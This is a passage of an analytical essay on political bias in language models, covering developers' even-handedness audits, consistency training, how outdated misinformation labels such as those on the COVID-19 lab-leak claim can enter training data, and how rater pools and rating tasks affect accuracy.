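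A persona makes it hard to tell whether the finding reflects the model's own tendencies. If a researcher tells a model to answer as a committed conservative, and conservatives tend to misread a certain table, a model that misreads it may just be imitating them accurately. Such an experiment can show that a model can produce biased readings on request. To find out whether it does so by default, researchers have to test it without the persona, as Yang did.

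### What developers' audits grade

Developers publish tests that resemble mirrored questions but mostly grade how a model writes. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, where the two requests in each pair take opposing political perspectives. The tasks include writing an essay or a joke and evaluating the evidence for a position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether the tested model engaged equally with both requests, whether it mentioned opposing views and whether it refused.

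Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 (66). Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 per cent of its answers, and no model refused more than 9 per cent of requests. Anthropic used a Claude model to grade the answers, including those from its own models, but GPT-5 agreed with the Claude grader's verdicts on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time. Human graders in a similar test agreed with each other only 85 per cent of the time.

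Graders can agree without measuring the right thing. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked. The two graders differed most over Llama 4.

The even-handedness measure also tells the grader to look for similar "strength of evidence" in the two answers. This instruction suits a pair of persuasive essays. But if a user asks for the research behind two opposing claims and only one has much, an honest model should give unequal answers, and a grader following the instruction may mark the model down.

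OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, with five versions of each topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) for:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several views are legitimate
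- declining to answer without good reason.

The older model o3 had the worst average score, 0.138, and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions affected the answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is weak evidence of how often bias appears in those that do.

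None of the five measures tests factual accuracy. OpenAI says its models' factual grounding should stay the same however a question is slanted, and notes that an answer can be biased even when its individual facts are correct. A model could also give false figures in a calm, balanced answer and do well on all five measures. The measure of one-sided coverage comes closest to testing factual judgement, because the grader must decide whether there is more than one legitimate view. For a question such as whether vaccines cause autism, that decision largely determines what a good answer should contain.

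Both audits are from late 2025 and cover models that the companies have since replaced. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model performs much like its predecessors on prompts about bias and integrity. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) report more recent scores for several companies' models in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, where they ran Anthropic's public test alongside one of their own.

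The Polarized Contrastive Pairs test has 50 pairs of subjects that play similar roles on opposite sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. A model has to argue for and against each subject. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole and offered narrower criticisms instead.

An AI grader then compares the two answers for differences in framing, using a list of 38 techniques such as selective caveats. This gives a score called Sentiment Consistency. Another score, Helpfulness Consistency, is the average helpfulness of the individual answers. (Despite its name, it does not measure consistency. A model that helped one side fully and the other slightly less would score higher than one that gave both sides the same mediocre help.)

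The table gives the percentages that Phan and colleagues report. The trained version of Qwen3-14B is their own.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 | 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 78.8 | 82 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9 | 51.6 | 82 |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5 | 95.1 | 98 |

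Gemini 3.1 Pro looks nearly even-handed on Anthropic's test and badly inconsistent in its framing on another. The tests use different prompts and scales, so the scores don't contradict each other, but a company could truthfully quote either. Neither test checks whether the model's claims are true.

Timoneda objects that developers' audits use only single exchanges and vary the prompt's slant rather than the user's identity. He found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. An average bias score would not have shown this change.

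Audits of tone are still useful. If a model lectures a user who asks for one side's arguments but writes a good essay when asked for the other's, the user has a fair complaint, even if every sentence in both answers is true. But a good score on such an audit is no reason to trust the model's answer about minimum wages and employment.

### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues also trained Qwen to do better on tests like theirs. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one answer that leaned left and one that leaned right. During training, Gemini rated each of Qwen's answers from 1 (left) to 5 (right) relative to those two examples, and the reward was highest at the midpoint, 3. A model could easily reach the midpoint by saying nothing, so the researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness reward, which was zero for a useless answer. On a separate set of prompts, they rewarded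 helpfulness alone and penalised hedging and refusal.

With about 500 prompts of each kind, this training roughly tripled Qwen's Sentiment Consistency and raised its Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6 to 95.1. A different model, GPT-5.5, graded the final answers, so the gains did not come only from Qwen learning what its training judge scored highly. The improvement on Anthropic's test is more impressive, because that test uses quite different prompts. Instructions in the prompt worked less well. Giving Claude models Anthropic's own instructions on even-handedness made framing more consistent but reduced helpfulness by about as much.

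If raters' convictions cause a lean in framing, consistency training can counteract it without anyone having to find those raters, because the reward comes from an AI judge and two machine-written examples rather than from raters. But the examples define what counts as balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if Gemini's left-leaning examples are milder than its right-leaning ones, the trained model will inherit the difference. They checked the examples for this, but have not tried examples written by people.

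For factual claims, training a model to answer at the midpoint between left-leaning and right-leaning examples can pull its answers away from the evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a claim with probability 0.95, but the left-leaning example treats the claim as certain and the right-leaning example gives it a probability of 0.5. The midpoint would be 0.75. A model that asserts claims above a threshold of 0.8 should assert this one, but its training would reward it for withholding the claim. The wish to appear balanced, rather than anyone's conviction, would have replaced the evidence, and that wish is also a value in a direct role.

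This need not happen on every topic. If both examples accept the same facts and differ only in emphasis, their midpoint keeps those facts without the slant. Phan and colleagues say that their method changes only what the two sides dispute and leaves consensus positions alone. They also warn that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus. The three further tests they describe measure how the model values different people's lives, whether it treats opposing requests alike, and which policies it prefers, but not whether its factual claims stayed accurate.

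Rewarding helpfulness carries a different risk. A model should not hedge when a user asks for a speech in favour of gun rights, but a hedge may be the correct answer when the user asks whether gun control reduces crime and the evidence is mixed. Training that penalises hedging in general could lower the standard of evidence the model applies to all claims, including those where a mistake would do serious harm.

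A developer could instead train a model to use evidence consistently. The developer would give the model the same invented study under labels that please opposite sides and reward it for reporting the same result each time, then change the study's results and reward the model for changing its report to match. To train verdicts as well as reports, the developer would have to state the prior probability and the threshold in the prompt, so that there is a correct answer to reward.

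The two kinds of consistency lead to different behaviour when the evidence is unequal. Suppose a claim that pleases the left has a probability of 0.95, a claim that pleases the right has a probability of 0.6, and the threshold for asserting either is 0.8. A model that uses evidence consistently will assert the first and withhold the second. If another pair has these probabilities reversed, it will assert only the claim that pleases the right. A model that has learned to treat both sides the same must, in each pair, either assert a claim below the threshold or withhold one above it.

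## What does a model learn from claims once labelled misinformation?

A developer can train a model to use evidence consistently only if somebody supplies the right answers, and the verdicts of fact-checkers and social media platforms are a tempting source. Most of these verdicts are probably correct. But in 2020 and 2021 platforms removed or restricted some claims that have since proved true or remain unresolved, and a model trained on the original verdicts might keep rejecting those claims. Documents from the time show that fear of harm influenced several of these decisions, but they rarely show whether dislike of the people making the claims did too.

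### The laboratory origin of COVID-19

On 8 February 2021, Facebook began removing posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made or manufactured. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a post that Facebook kept updating, listed this among "debunked" claims and cited consultations with the World Health Organization (WHO) and other health bodies. Facebook reversed the policy on 26 May 2021, citing "ongoing investigations" into the origin of the virus but no new finding. President Biden ordered a new intelligence review the same day.

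Nine days earlier, PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had withdrawn its September 2020 "Pants on Fire" verdict on a virologist's claim that the virus was man-made. It now called the claim unsupported and in dispute.

Facebook's rule was narrower than the laboratory hypothesis. An Arabic-language Al Jazeera article, *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا*, points out that a natural virus that researchers had collected from bats could also escape from a laboratory. It also reports that, according to a US assessment declassified in 2023, nearly all the intelligence agencies thought the virus had not been genetically engineered. Facebook's announcement does not show how moderators treated posts that alleged only a leak.

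Nobody yet knows where SARS-CoV-2 came from. In June 2025, after an advisory group of 27 experts published its report, WHO (2025) said that all hypotheses remained open, including a laboratory leak. The group found that the available evidence supported a jump from animals, according to Global News. But China had not provided hundreds of early viral sequences or details of work at Wuhan's laboratories. WHO's director-general said that WHO had not seen other governments' intelligence reports either, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*.

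American agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. In *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article that favours the laboratory explanation, Hart quotes an intelligence memo from January 2025. By then the CIA had joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in thinking a research-related incident more likely, but with low confidence. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still thought natural contact with an animal was more likely. The director of national intelligence released more documents in June 2026, but Çebi Demir (2026) reported in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* that the agencies had reached no definitive conclusion. In November 2026 a retired CIA officer was still disputing the government's reasons for withholding other records, according to Kamb (2026) in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over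 COVID origins records*.

Under Facebook's stated policy, the label in February 2021 meant that a claim was both false and potentially harmful. In a request for advice to the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, Facebook's parent company said it removed a claim only during a public health emergency, and only if health authorities said both that the claim was false and that it could contribute to imminent physical harm (Meta, 2022). But the February announcement gives no evidence that the claim was false and does not explain how believing it would injure anyone. The company may have wanted to protect Asian Americans, whom some people blamed for the virus, or may have disliked the politicians who promoted the theory, but the announcement does not show whether either was a motive.

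Even a good reason for caution would not have justified calling the laboratory-origin claim "debunked". Suppose the evidence gives a laboratory origin a probability of 0.3, and the threshold for asserting anything about the question is 0.8. Neither "it came from a laboratory", at 0.3, nor "it did not", at 0.7, meets the threshold, so neither should be asserted. Fear of harm might justify limiting the spread of an unproven claim, but calling the claim false is a separate assertion that needs its own evidence.

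### Hunter Biden's laptop

On 14 October 2020, about three weeks before the US presidential election, the *New York Post* published emails from a laptop that Joe Biden's son Hunter had reportedly left at a repair shop. Facebook limited the story's spread while it waited for fact-checkers. Twitter blocked links to the story under a rule against hacked material, then lifted the block within about two days. On 19 October, 51 former intelligence officials wrote that the affair looked like a Russian information operation. They added that they had no evidence of Russian involvement and did not know whether the emails were genuine.

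In March 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that security experts had authenticated nearly 22,000 emails from a copy of the laptop's drive, though they could not verify most of the data. Federal prosecutors used the laptop as evidence at Hunter Biden's trial on gun charges in June 2024. The laptop was real, but that does not establish that Joe Biden acted corruptly, as many people who shared the story thought it did.

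When the platforms first acted on the story, Facebook was waiting for a verdict on its accuracy, and Twitter objected to how the *Post* might have obtained the material. A dataset that listed the story as misinformation would therefore include a finding that it was false, which neither company had made.

The documents fit a high threshold better than a judgement of the evidence. In internal messages that Twitter's new owner gave to journalists in December 2022, a company lawyer argued that it was reasonable to assume the material might have been hacked, and to be cautious. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Congress in August 2024 that the FBI had warned his company about a possible Russian operation, and that in hindsight Facebook should not have demoted the story. But other Twitter employees doubted that the rule applied, and the messages don't rule out that some people at either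 company disliked a story that could help Donald Trump.

### Masks

Platforms later removed a claim about masks that officials had once made. On 29 February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks did not protect the general public, and that communities would be at risk if health workers could not get them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended cloth face coverings on 3 April, and WHO broadened its advice on 5 June. By 2022 Meta was removing claims that a properly worn mask does not help prevent the spread of COVID-19.

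A shortage in hospitals is a good reason for the public not to buy masks, but it isn't evidence about whether masks work. If officials called masks ineffective to save them for hospitals, their values played the direct role in a factual claim. But they may have believed what they said, because in February 2020 nobody knew how often people without symptoms spread the virus. Adams's message contains both the factual claim and the worry about supplies, and we can't tell from it whether he made the claim because of the worry.

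The later label was also too simple. A large trial in Bangladeshi villages found that promoting surgical masks reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 11 per cent. In 2023 the editor of Cochrane, which reviews medical research, called the results of its review of such trials inconclusive. This evidence supports neither the claim that masks do not help nor a rule that treats the question as settled.

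Official verdicts on airborne spread reversed. On 28 March 2020 WHO told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. By 2022 Meta listed the claim that COVID-19 cannot spread through the air among those it would remove. Someone labelling claims from official verdicts in early 2020 would have marked that claim true, but would have marked it false two years later using Meta's list.

### How often do verdicts change?

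These cases are famous because the verdicts changed, so they can't show how often verdicts change. Meta also removed claims that 5G mobile networks cause COVID-19, and no evidence has since emerged to support them. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion 2022-01, Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023) mentions others that also remain unsupported, such as claims that vaccines make people magnetic or that masks contain harmful worms.

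There seems to be no good estimate of how often fact-checkers reverse a verdict, and the nearest evidence is on how often they agree with each other. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, identified 749 claims checked by both PolitiFact and Snopes, another American organisation. After allowing for small differences between the rating scales, they found one real conflict. This suggests that most verdicts do not depend on who checks the claim. But organisations that consult the same experts can make the same mistake, as may happen when they rely on an early consensus in a pandemic.

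Meta's figures are of limited use here. Between March 2020 and July 2022 it removed 27 million pieces of content as COVID-19 misinformation and restored 1.3 million of them on appeal, or just under 5 per cent. The figures count posts rather than judgments about whether claims were true, and Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity. A restored post may also be wrong. For example, in January 2021 the Oversight Board made Facebook restore a French post that called a combination of hydroxychloroquine and an antibiotic a cure, because the company had not shown that the post would cause imminent harm.

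A list will also show few corrections if nobody rechecks it. The Oversight Board found in April 2023 that Meta had never asked the health authorities to re-evaluate the 80 or so claims on its list.

Labels can also disappear for reasons unrelated to evidence. Engadget's *Meta rolls back COVID-19 misinformation rules in many countries* reports that Meta later dropped its COVID-19 rules in many countries because WHO had ended the global emergency. The change did not make the 5G theory more plausible, but a model could learn that it did from a dataset that recorded only which posts Meta removed and which it left up.

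### From verdict to penalty

A verdict that a claim is misinformation can reach a language model through fact-check datasets, platforms' moderation records, instructions to raters, and raters' memories of the news. It tends to arrive without its date or the reason for it.

*"Liar, Liar Pants on Fire"* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a widely used dataset of about 12,800 short statements that PolitiFact had rated. Each entry gives the statement, its rating and details such as the speaker's name, job and party. The original dataset doesn't record when or why PolitiFact made each judgement, though other researchers later released a version with the reasons. Anybody who compiled a similar dataset in early 2021 and never updated it would still have PolitiFact's withdrawn verdict on the claim that the virus was man-made.

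Moderation records can apply one fact-checking verdict to many posts. According to Rosen, Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts in March 2020 on the basis of around 4,000 fact-checking articles, an average of 10,000 posts per article, using software that finds duplicates of a debunked story. A model trained on those posts would be learning from only about 4,000 separate judgements, and one mistaken article could affect thousands of examples. Meta has trained classifiers in 19 languages to find posts that probably break its rules. AI companies seldom describe their training data in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether chatbots have also been trained on such records.

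The reasons can disappear even sooner, when a platform turns an expert's answer into an entry on a list. In one exchange that the Oversight Board reviewed, Meta asked a health authority whether it was false that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks, and whether the claim could lead people to refuse vaccination. The authority replied that there was "no evidence" that they do. It also mentioned reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, especially in male adolescents and young men, and said that unfounded fear could lead to refusal. An entry that simply marks the claim as false would leave out the myocarditis cases, the separate point about harm, and the fact that the authority was describing the evidence at the time.

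Instructions to raters can have a similar effect. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters that if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should point out that she never did, rather than say that the reason is unclear. This is good advice about a settled fact. But in March 2021, a rater might have applied it to a user who asked how the virus had escaped from the laboratory. The rater might then have rewarded an answer saying that scientists had debunked the idea, when the accurate answer was that nobody had shown that the virus had escaped from a laboratory.

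A rater with a minute or two for each comparison may also rely on memory. A rater who read in 2020 that the laboratory theory was a conspiracy theory, and missed the later corrections, will tend to reject an answer that says the question is open. That rating looks the same as one from a person who hates the theory's supporters. Nobody appears to have measured how common these outdated memories are among raters.

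Adding newer ratings does not solve the problem unless there are a great many of them. Suppose that in March 2021, 90 of every 100 raters preferred an answer that dismissed the laboratory theory to one that called the question open. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the dismissive answer gets a lead of $\ln(90/10)$, or about 2.2 points. The developer later collects new ratings, in which raters split evenly, but these make up only a tenth of the total. The share preferring the dismissive answer is now

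$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.86,$$

and its lead falls only to about 1.8 points. Since the ratings carry no dates, the reward model cannot learn that the new ones replace the old ones, and it will penalise the open answer in any year. A developer who had kept the dates could simply discard the old ratings or have people rate those pairs again.

### Do models update?

Research on outdated facts suggests that models do not always use the newest information in their training data. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 models, whose training text ran to 2022, often answered questions about changing facts with information from around 2019. Further training could shift their answers towards a more recent year, so the models had already learned the newer information.

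Many chatbots can now search for documents before answering (retrieval). This helps only if the model relies on what it finds. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave models text that contradicted the models' original answers. The models usually accepted a coherent text when it was the only one they were given. When they were given evidence on both sides, they tended to favour the side that agreed with their original answers.

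Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested the opposite danger in *ClashEval* by putting errors into documents about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. Overall, six leading models of the time replaced a correct answer with the document's false one in more than 60 per cent of cases. They were more likely to keep the correct answer when the error was very implausible or when they had been confident in their original answer.

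None of these three studies used claims that had lost a misinformation label, and all of them tested models that developers have since replaced. Still, the findings suggest that an old verdict would be hardest to correct when a model is confident in it and sees documents on both sides, because each condition made models more likely to keep their first answer. If thousands of articles had called the laboratory theory debunked, a model might be confident in that verdict, and a search would return conflicting documents. Yang's finding that some current agents interpret identical data differently for vaccines and alcohol is consistent with this pattern, although those agents' beliefs about vaccines were well founded.

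A direct test would use both claims whose labels were withdrawn and claims whose labels held. Researchers would ask a model about each claim, then show it dated documents from before and after the verdict changed. A model that updates well should stop calling the laboratory theory debunked, but it should not accept the 5G theory just because a recent article supports it. The test needs both kinds of claim because a model that agreed with every new document would score perfectly on the withdrawn labels alone.

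Teaching a model to trust the latest official source would not work either. The White House revised its page *Lab Leak* (2025), subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19", in August 2025, two months after WHO said that every hypothesis remained open. But the page presents no new scientific study, according to Al Jazeera, and mostly repeats a congressional subcommittee's conclusions from December 2024. A model that preferred the page because it was newer would again be treating an open question as settled.

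### The defence of early labels

People who label claims in an emergency can reason well and still be wrong. If a platform lists 80 claims as false, and the evidence makes each 95 per cent likely to be false, we should expect about four to be true. Finding those four later does not show that anybody was careless or biased. Meta says information about the virus was sparse and sometimes contradictory when it began removing claims. If it had waited for certainty, it would have left up posts that recommended drinking bleach as a cure.

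This is a good defence of a label that matched the evidence available at the time. It does not excuse describing an open question as closed, because the evidence for doubt was available then too. The *Washington Post* corrected a February 2020 article that had called the laboratory theory debunked, explaining that there had been no determination about the virus's origin "then as now". The defence also does not excuse counting the harm a claim might do as evidence against it.

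A platform that acts on incomplete evidence also has a duty to review its decisions later. The Oversight Board asked Meta to regularly review its list of claims it considered false, explain why it considered each one false, and keep a record of changes. An AI developer could also use that record to see which verdicts no longer applied.

The defence applies to the person who made the judgement in 2021, using the evidence available then. A developer who trains a model on that judgement in 2026 has five more years of evidence to consult, and the model will answer people who want to know what is true now.

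## Would a different pool of raters remove the influence?

A developer that replaces its old ratings could recruit new raters with a balanced mix of political views. This can stop a model from leaning towards one side, but it doesn't make the ratings follow the evidence more closely.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 raters, 60 follow the evidence, 30 always favour side one, and 10 always favour side two. They compare each of two mirrored claims, one pleasing to each side, with an answer that leaves the claim out. When the evidence for both claims is strong, the claim that pleases side one wins 90 per cent of the ratings and the claim that pleases side two wins 70 per cent. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these shares into reward leads of $\ln(90/10)$, or about 2.2, and $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85.

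If each side has 20 committed raters instead, each claim wins 80 per cent and has a lead of about 1.4. The table also includes a third pool and the results when the evidence is too weak to justify either claim.

| Follow the evidence / favour side one / favour side two | Strong evidence: claim pleasing side one, side two | Weak evidence: claim pleasing side one, side two |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 90%, 70% | 30%, 10% |
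| 60 / 20 / 20 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% |
| 10 / 45 / 45 | 55%, 55% | 45%, 45% |

Balancing the pool keeps the ratings from favoring one side, but raters' convictions still affect the ratings. Stronger evidence changes 60 of every 100 ratings in the two pools with 60 evidence-followers, but only 10 of every 100 in the third pool. A reward model trained on the third pool's ratings would favor neither side, and its scores would barely depend on the evidence.

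Recruiting equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans might not remove the tilt. If 60 per cent of one party's raters are committed on a topic and only 20 per cent of the other's are, an evenly split pool of 100 has 30 committed raters from one party and 10 from the other, as in the first row. Party balance also can't correct a mistake that raters from both parties make.

Screening raters for consistency, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes, could make the tilt worse, because committed raters are very consistent. If the screening removes 20 of the 60 evidence-followers from the first pool and nobody else, the two claims win 87.5 and 62.5 per cent when the evidence is strong, and the gap between them grows from 20 points to 25.

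### The case for diverse raters

The philosophers González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue for more varied raters in *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* They start from Longino's view that the quality of knowledge depends on how a community organises its work. People in different social positions notice different things. For example, when more women entered primatology, they drew attention to the active role of females. Comparing viewpoints also exposes assumptions that people who share a viewpoint would not question.

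Some of InstructGPT's raters answered a voluntary survey about themselves. About 22 per cent of the respondents were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. A group like that might miss errors that would be obvious to, say, a retired factory worker.

A representative pool of raters can still get facts wrong. If five per cent of adults can read an epidemiological study properly, a representative pool of 100 raters has five such people, and the other 95 can outvote them. Coyne distinguishes a representative pool from a diverse one, which only has to contain a wide range of relevant differences. He also points out that the value of either depends on the raters' job. Representation contributes directly to fairness when raters have authority over a system's behaviour, but worries about it are misplaced when raters only stand in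 for the designers. For factual questions, raters are useful as a source of evidence, so a developer should want people who know different things, in whatever proportions reveal the most errors.

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt acknowledge that accuracy may suffer if raters lack expertise, and suggest giving more weight to raters who have it. They would exclude racist and sexist values, perhaps using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a boundary, but admit that someone has to decide where the boundary lies.

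Their argument supports diverse criticism better than diverse voting. Longino's communities improve their conclusions because members answer each other's objections, whereas raters usually just choose an answer. The philosophers recognise this problem too, and recommend that raters who disagree discuss and revise their ratings. But they also raise the possibility of asking some raters for deliberately liberal judgements and others for conservative ones, so that the two balance each other. If every rater always backed their assigned side, each claim in the example would win 50 per cent of the ratings, however good the evidence was. It would be much better to ask each side to look for errors in the other's favourite answers.

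### Balanced crowds and professional fact-checkers

Research on news articles gives some idea of how well politically balanced groups judge facts. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, used 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans each rated 20 articles from only the headline and opening sentence, taking about 36 seconds per article on average.

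The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average, and at only 0.56 on political articles. The average rating of a balanced crowd of 22 people who also saw the publisher's name correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.66. The crowd's correlation is higher, but the comparison favours it because an average of three ratings is less noisy than a single rating and so easier to match. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) examined these results and noted that the crowd did slightly worse than one fact-checker when both had to match a single fact-checker.

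Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Moderating with the Mob* that ordinary users cannot effectively identify false news in real time. They collected ratings of 135 popular articles from low-quality websites within 72 hours of publication. In *A Modest Ox*, two members of the team, Sanderson and Tucker (2021), report that random and balanced crowds matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63 per cent of the time, compared with 72.8 per cent for a single professional. They suggest that their articles were harder to judge than Allen's and that their crowds had less outside coverage to draw on, since many of Allen's articles were months or years old. Resnick and colleagues add that with so few articles, a gap of about seven points could be due to chance.

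Neither study gives much reason to think that political balance improves accuracy. Allen and colleagues found that Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a crowd of Democrats alone was not significantly better than a balanced one. A developer who doesn't know which party is more accurate on a topic therefore loses little accuracy by recruiting both. But these results are averages over many articles, which could hide errors in opposite directions on claims that appeal to opposite sides.

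Fact-checkers are also an imperfect standard. In Resnick and colleagues' study, liberal raters agreed with journalists more than conservative raters did. The researchers could not tell whether the liberals knew more or shared a bias with the journalists.

### Changing the task

A rater may misread the evidence, score an answer higher because they like its conclusion, or disagree with the developer about which error is worse. The table shows which of these problems each alternative to a balanced pool could correct in principle.

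| Change | Misread evidence | Bonus for a congenial conclusion | Disputed error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert raters | Yes | No | No |
| Reading sources before rating | Yes | Partly | No |
| Separate scores for accuracy and liking | No | Partly | Only with a further score for harm |
| Hidden political cues | Partly | Yes, if the cue can be hidden | No |
| Rewards checked against known answers | Yes | Yes | The developer sets the costs |

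Expert raters should misread less, but they can still have their own convictions and views about error. The closest available studies measured knowledgeable laypeople. In Godel and colleagues' study, crowds with high political knowledge reached 64 per cent, barely better than the other crowds. Allen and colleagues found that crowds of politically knowledgeable people needed only about half as many raters to match the level of agreement among fact-checkers, but a large crowd of them was not significantly better than a large mixed one. A developer also has to choose the experts, and could get the answer it wants on minimum wages by choosing economists who already hold that view.

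There is better evidence for having raters read sources first. Resnick and colleagues asked liberal, moderate and conservative crowd workers how misleading 368 articles were. Some workers only read the article. Others also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. A third group reviewed links the searchers had submitted, including those most popular with liberals and with conservatives. The correlation between average liberal and conservative ratings was 0.82 without research, 0.88 with searching and 0.90 with reviewing. On the political articles in Allen's set, it rose from 0.69 without research to 0.81 with searching and 0.79 with reviewing, but it hardly changed on Godel's articles.

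About 15 workers who had searched predicted a journalist's rating as well as three other journalists did. In the other two groups, even 54 workers could not match the three journalists. The researchers suspect that people who review the same links make the same mistakes, so averaging their ratings helps less. The searchers may also have been more diligent to begin with, since only 28 per cent of the people assigned to search qualified for the study, compared with 41 per cent of those assigned to do no research. Greater diligence doesn't explain the result for reviewers, who showed the most agreement across party lines but qualified at about the same rate as people who did no research.

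Research can reduce a bonus's effect on ratings without changing what raters want. The sympathetic rater described earlier asserts a claim once she puts its probability at 0.4, although the proper threshold is 0.8. Her bonus therefore changes her rating only when her estimate falls between the two thresholds. If a good source moves her estimate from 0.6 to 0.9 or to 0.2, she gives the same rating as a colleague with no bonus.

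Showing raters arguments from both sides also seems to help. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In some sessions two AI advisers argued opposite sides, with references, and in others a single adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (61.4 to 60.0). Judges who started with the right answer ended up wrong about half the time when the single adviser argued for the wrong one.

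Debate improved both groups by about seven points. But they started only two points apart, so the experiment shows more about correcting misread evidence than about overcoming convictions. Each session also took about 11 minutes, a long time for one rating.

Separate scores let a rater mark an answer as accurate but unwelcome. Phan and colleagues had an AI judge score slant and helpfulness separately in their consistency training. A fully helpful answer could score 12 points if it was balanced but only 3 if it was strongly slanted. Accuracy could also have its own score, but their figures don't show what effect that would have.

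Raters may still let liking affect their accuracy scores, as crowd workers may have done when they overrated statements by politicians they liked. If raters score liking and accuracy separately, the developer can at least see how closely the two scores are correlated. Resnick and colleagues asked a separate question about how much harm misinformation on the article's topic would do, because they feared that some raters would otherwise let importance affect their judgements of accuracy. This is a sensible way to keep the consequences of error out of an estimate of the evidence, but they had no comparison group that wasn't asked the question.

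Hiding political cues from raters has had less encouraging results. When Allen and colleagues hid the publisher's name, the correlation between the crowd's ratings and the fact-checkers' fell by 0.03 to 0.06. Readers can use a name like Breitbart to judge an article's reliability as well as its politics. In a chatbot answer, the cue is usually the conclusion itself, which the rater has to see. A developer could replace "minimum wage" with "policy X" and ask raters whether the attached studies support the answer. That would remove most of the political appeal, but it would also prevent raters from using relevant background knowledge.

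**Known answers** remove the need for a rater. The developer checks the model's answer against a key and rewards it accordingly, as developers already do for mathematics and code. The developer still has to decide how to treat an answer that says the evidence is unsettled. Suppose a true assertion earns 1 point, a false one loses $c$ points, and withholding earns 0. By the threshold formula, a model that maximises its expected reward will assert a claim when the claim's probability of being true is above $c/(1+c)$. This threshold is 0.8 when $c$ is 4 and falls to 0 when $c$ is 0, so that the model should assert any claim that could be true. People can still dispute how heavily to penalise errors, but the developer has to settle the question openly by choosing $c$.

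Training against an answer key works only for claims that have one, and the fact-checkers' disagreements suggest that many political claims do not. Rahman and colleagues had a key for their COVID-19 claims but used it to score the judges, not to train a model. Training on uncontroversial facts may also fail to produce even-handed judgements on other topics. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only on true and false statements, and the models still tended to favour left-leaning political statements.

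### What raters think their employer wants

In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism. They accept that human feedback has improved language models but deny that it can make them safe or ethical by itself. Part of their argument concerns vague instructions, and they cite experiments in which people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

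They also doubt that training on preferences can ensure honesty, because the reward model does most of the scoring and people have fewer chances to catch false answers. The critics add that a model can't express honest uncertainty because it has no insight into its own confidence. As an objection to calibration, this seems too strong. Calibration requires only that a model's confidence match its accuracy, so that, for example, it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it claims 80 per cent confidence. Anyone with an answer key can check this without knowing whether the model has insight into its own confidence.

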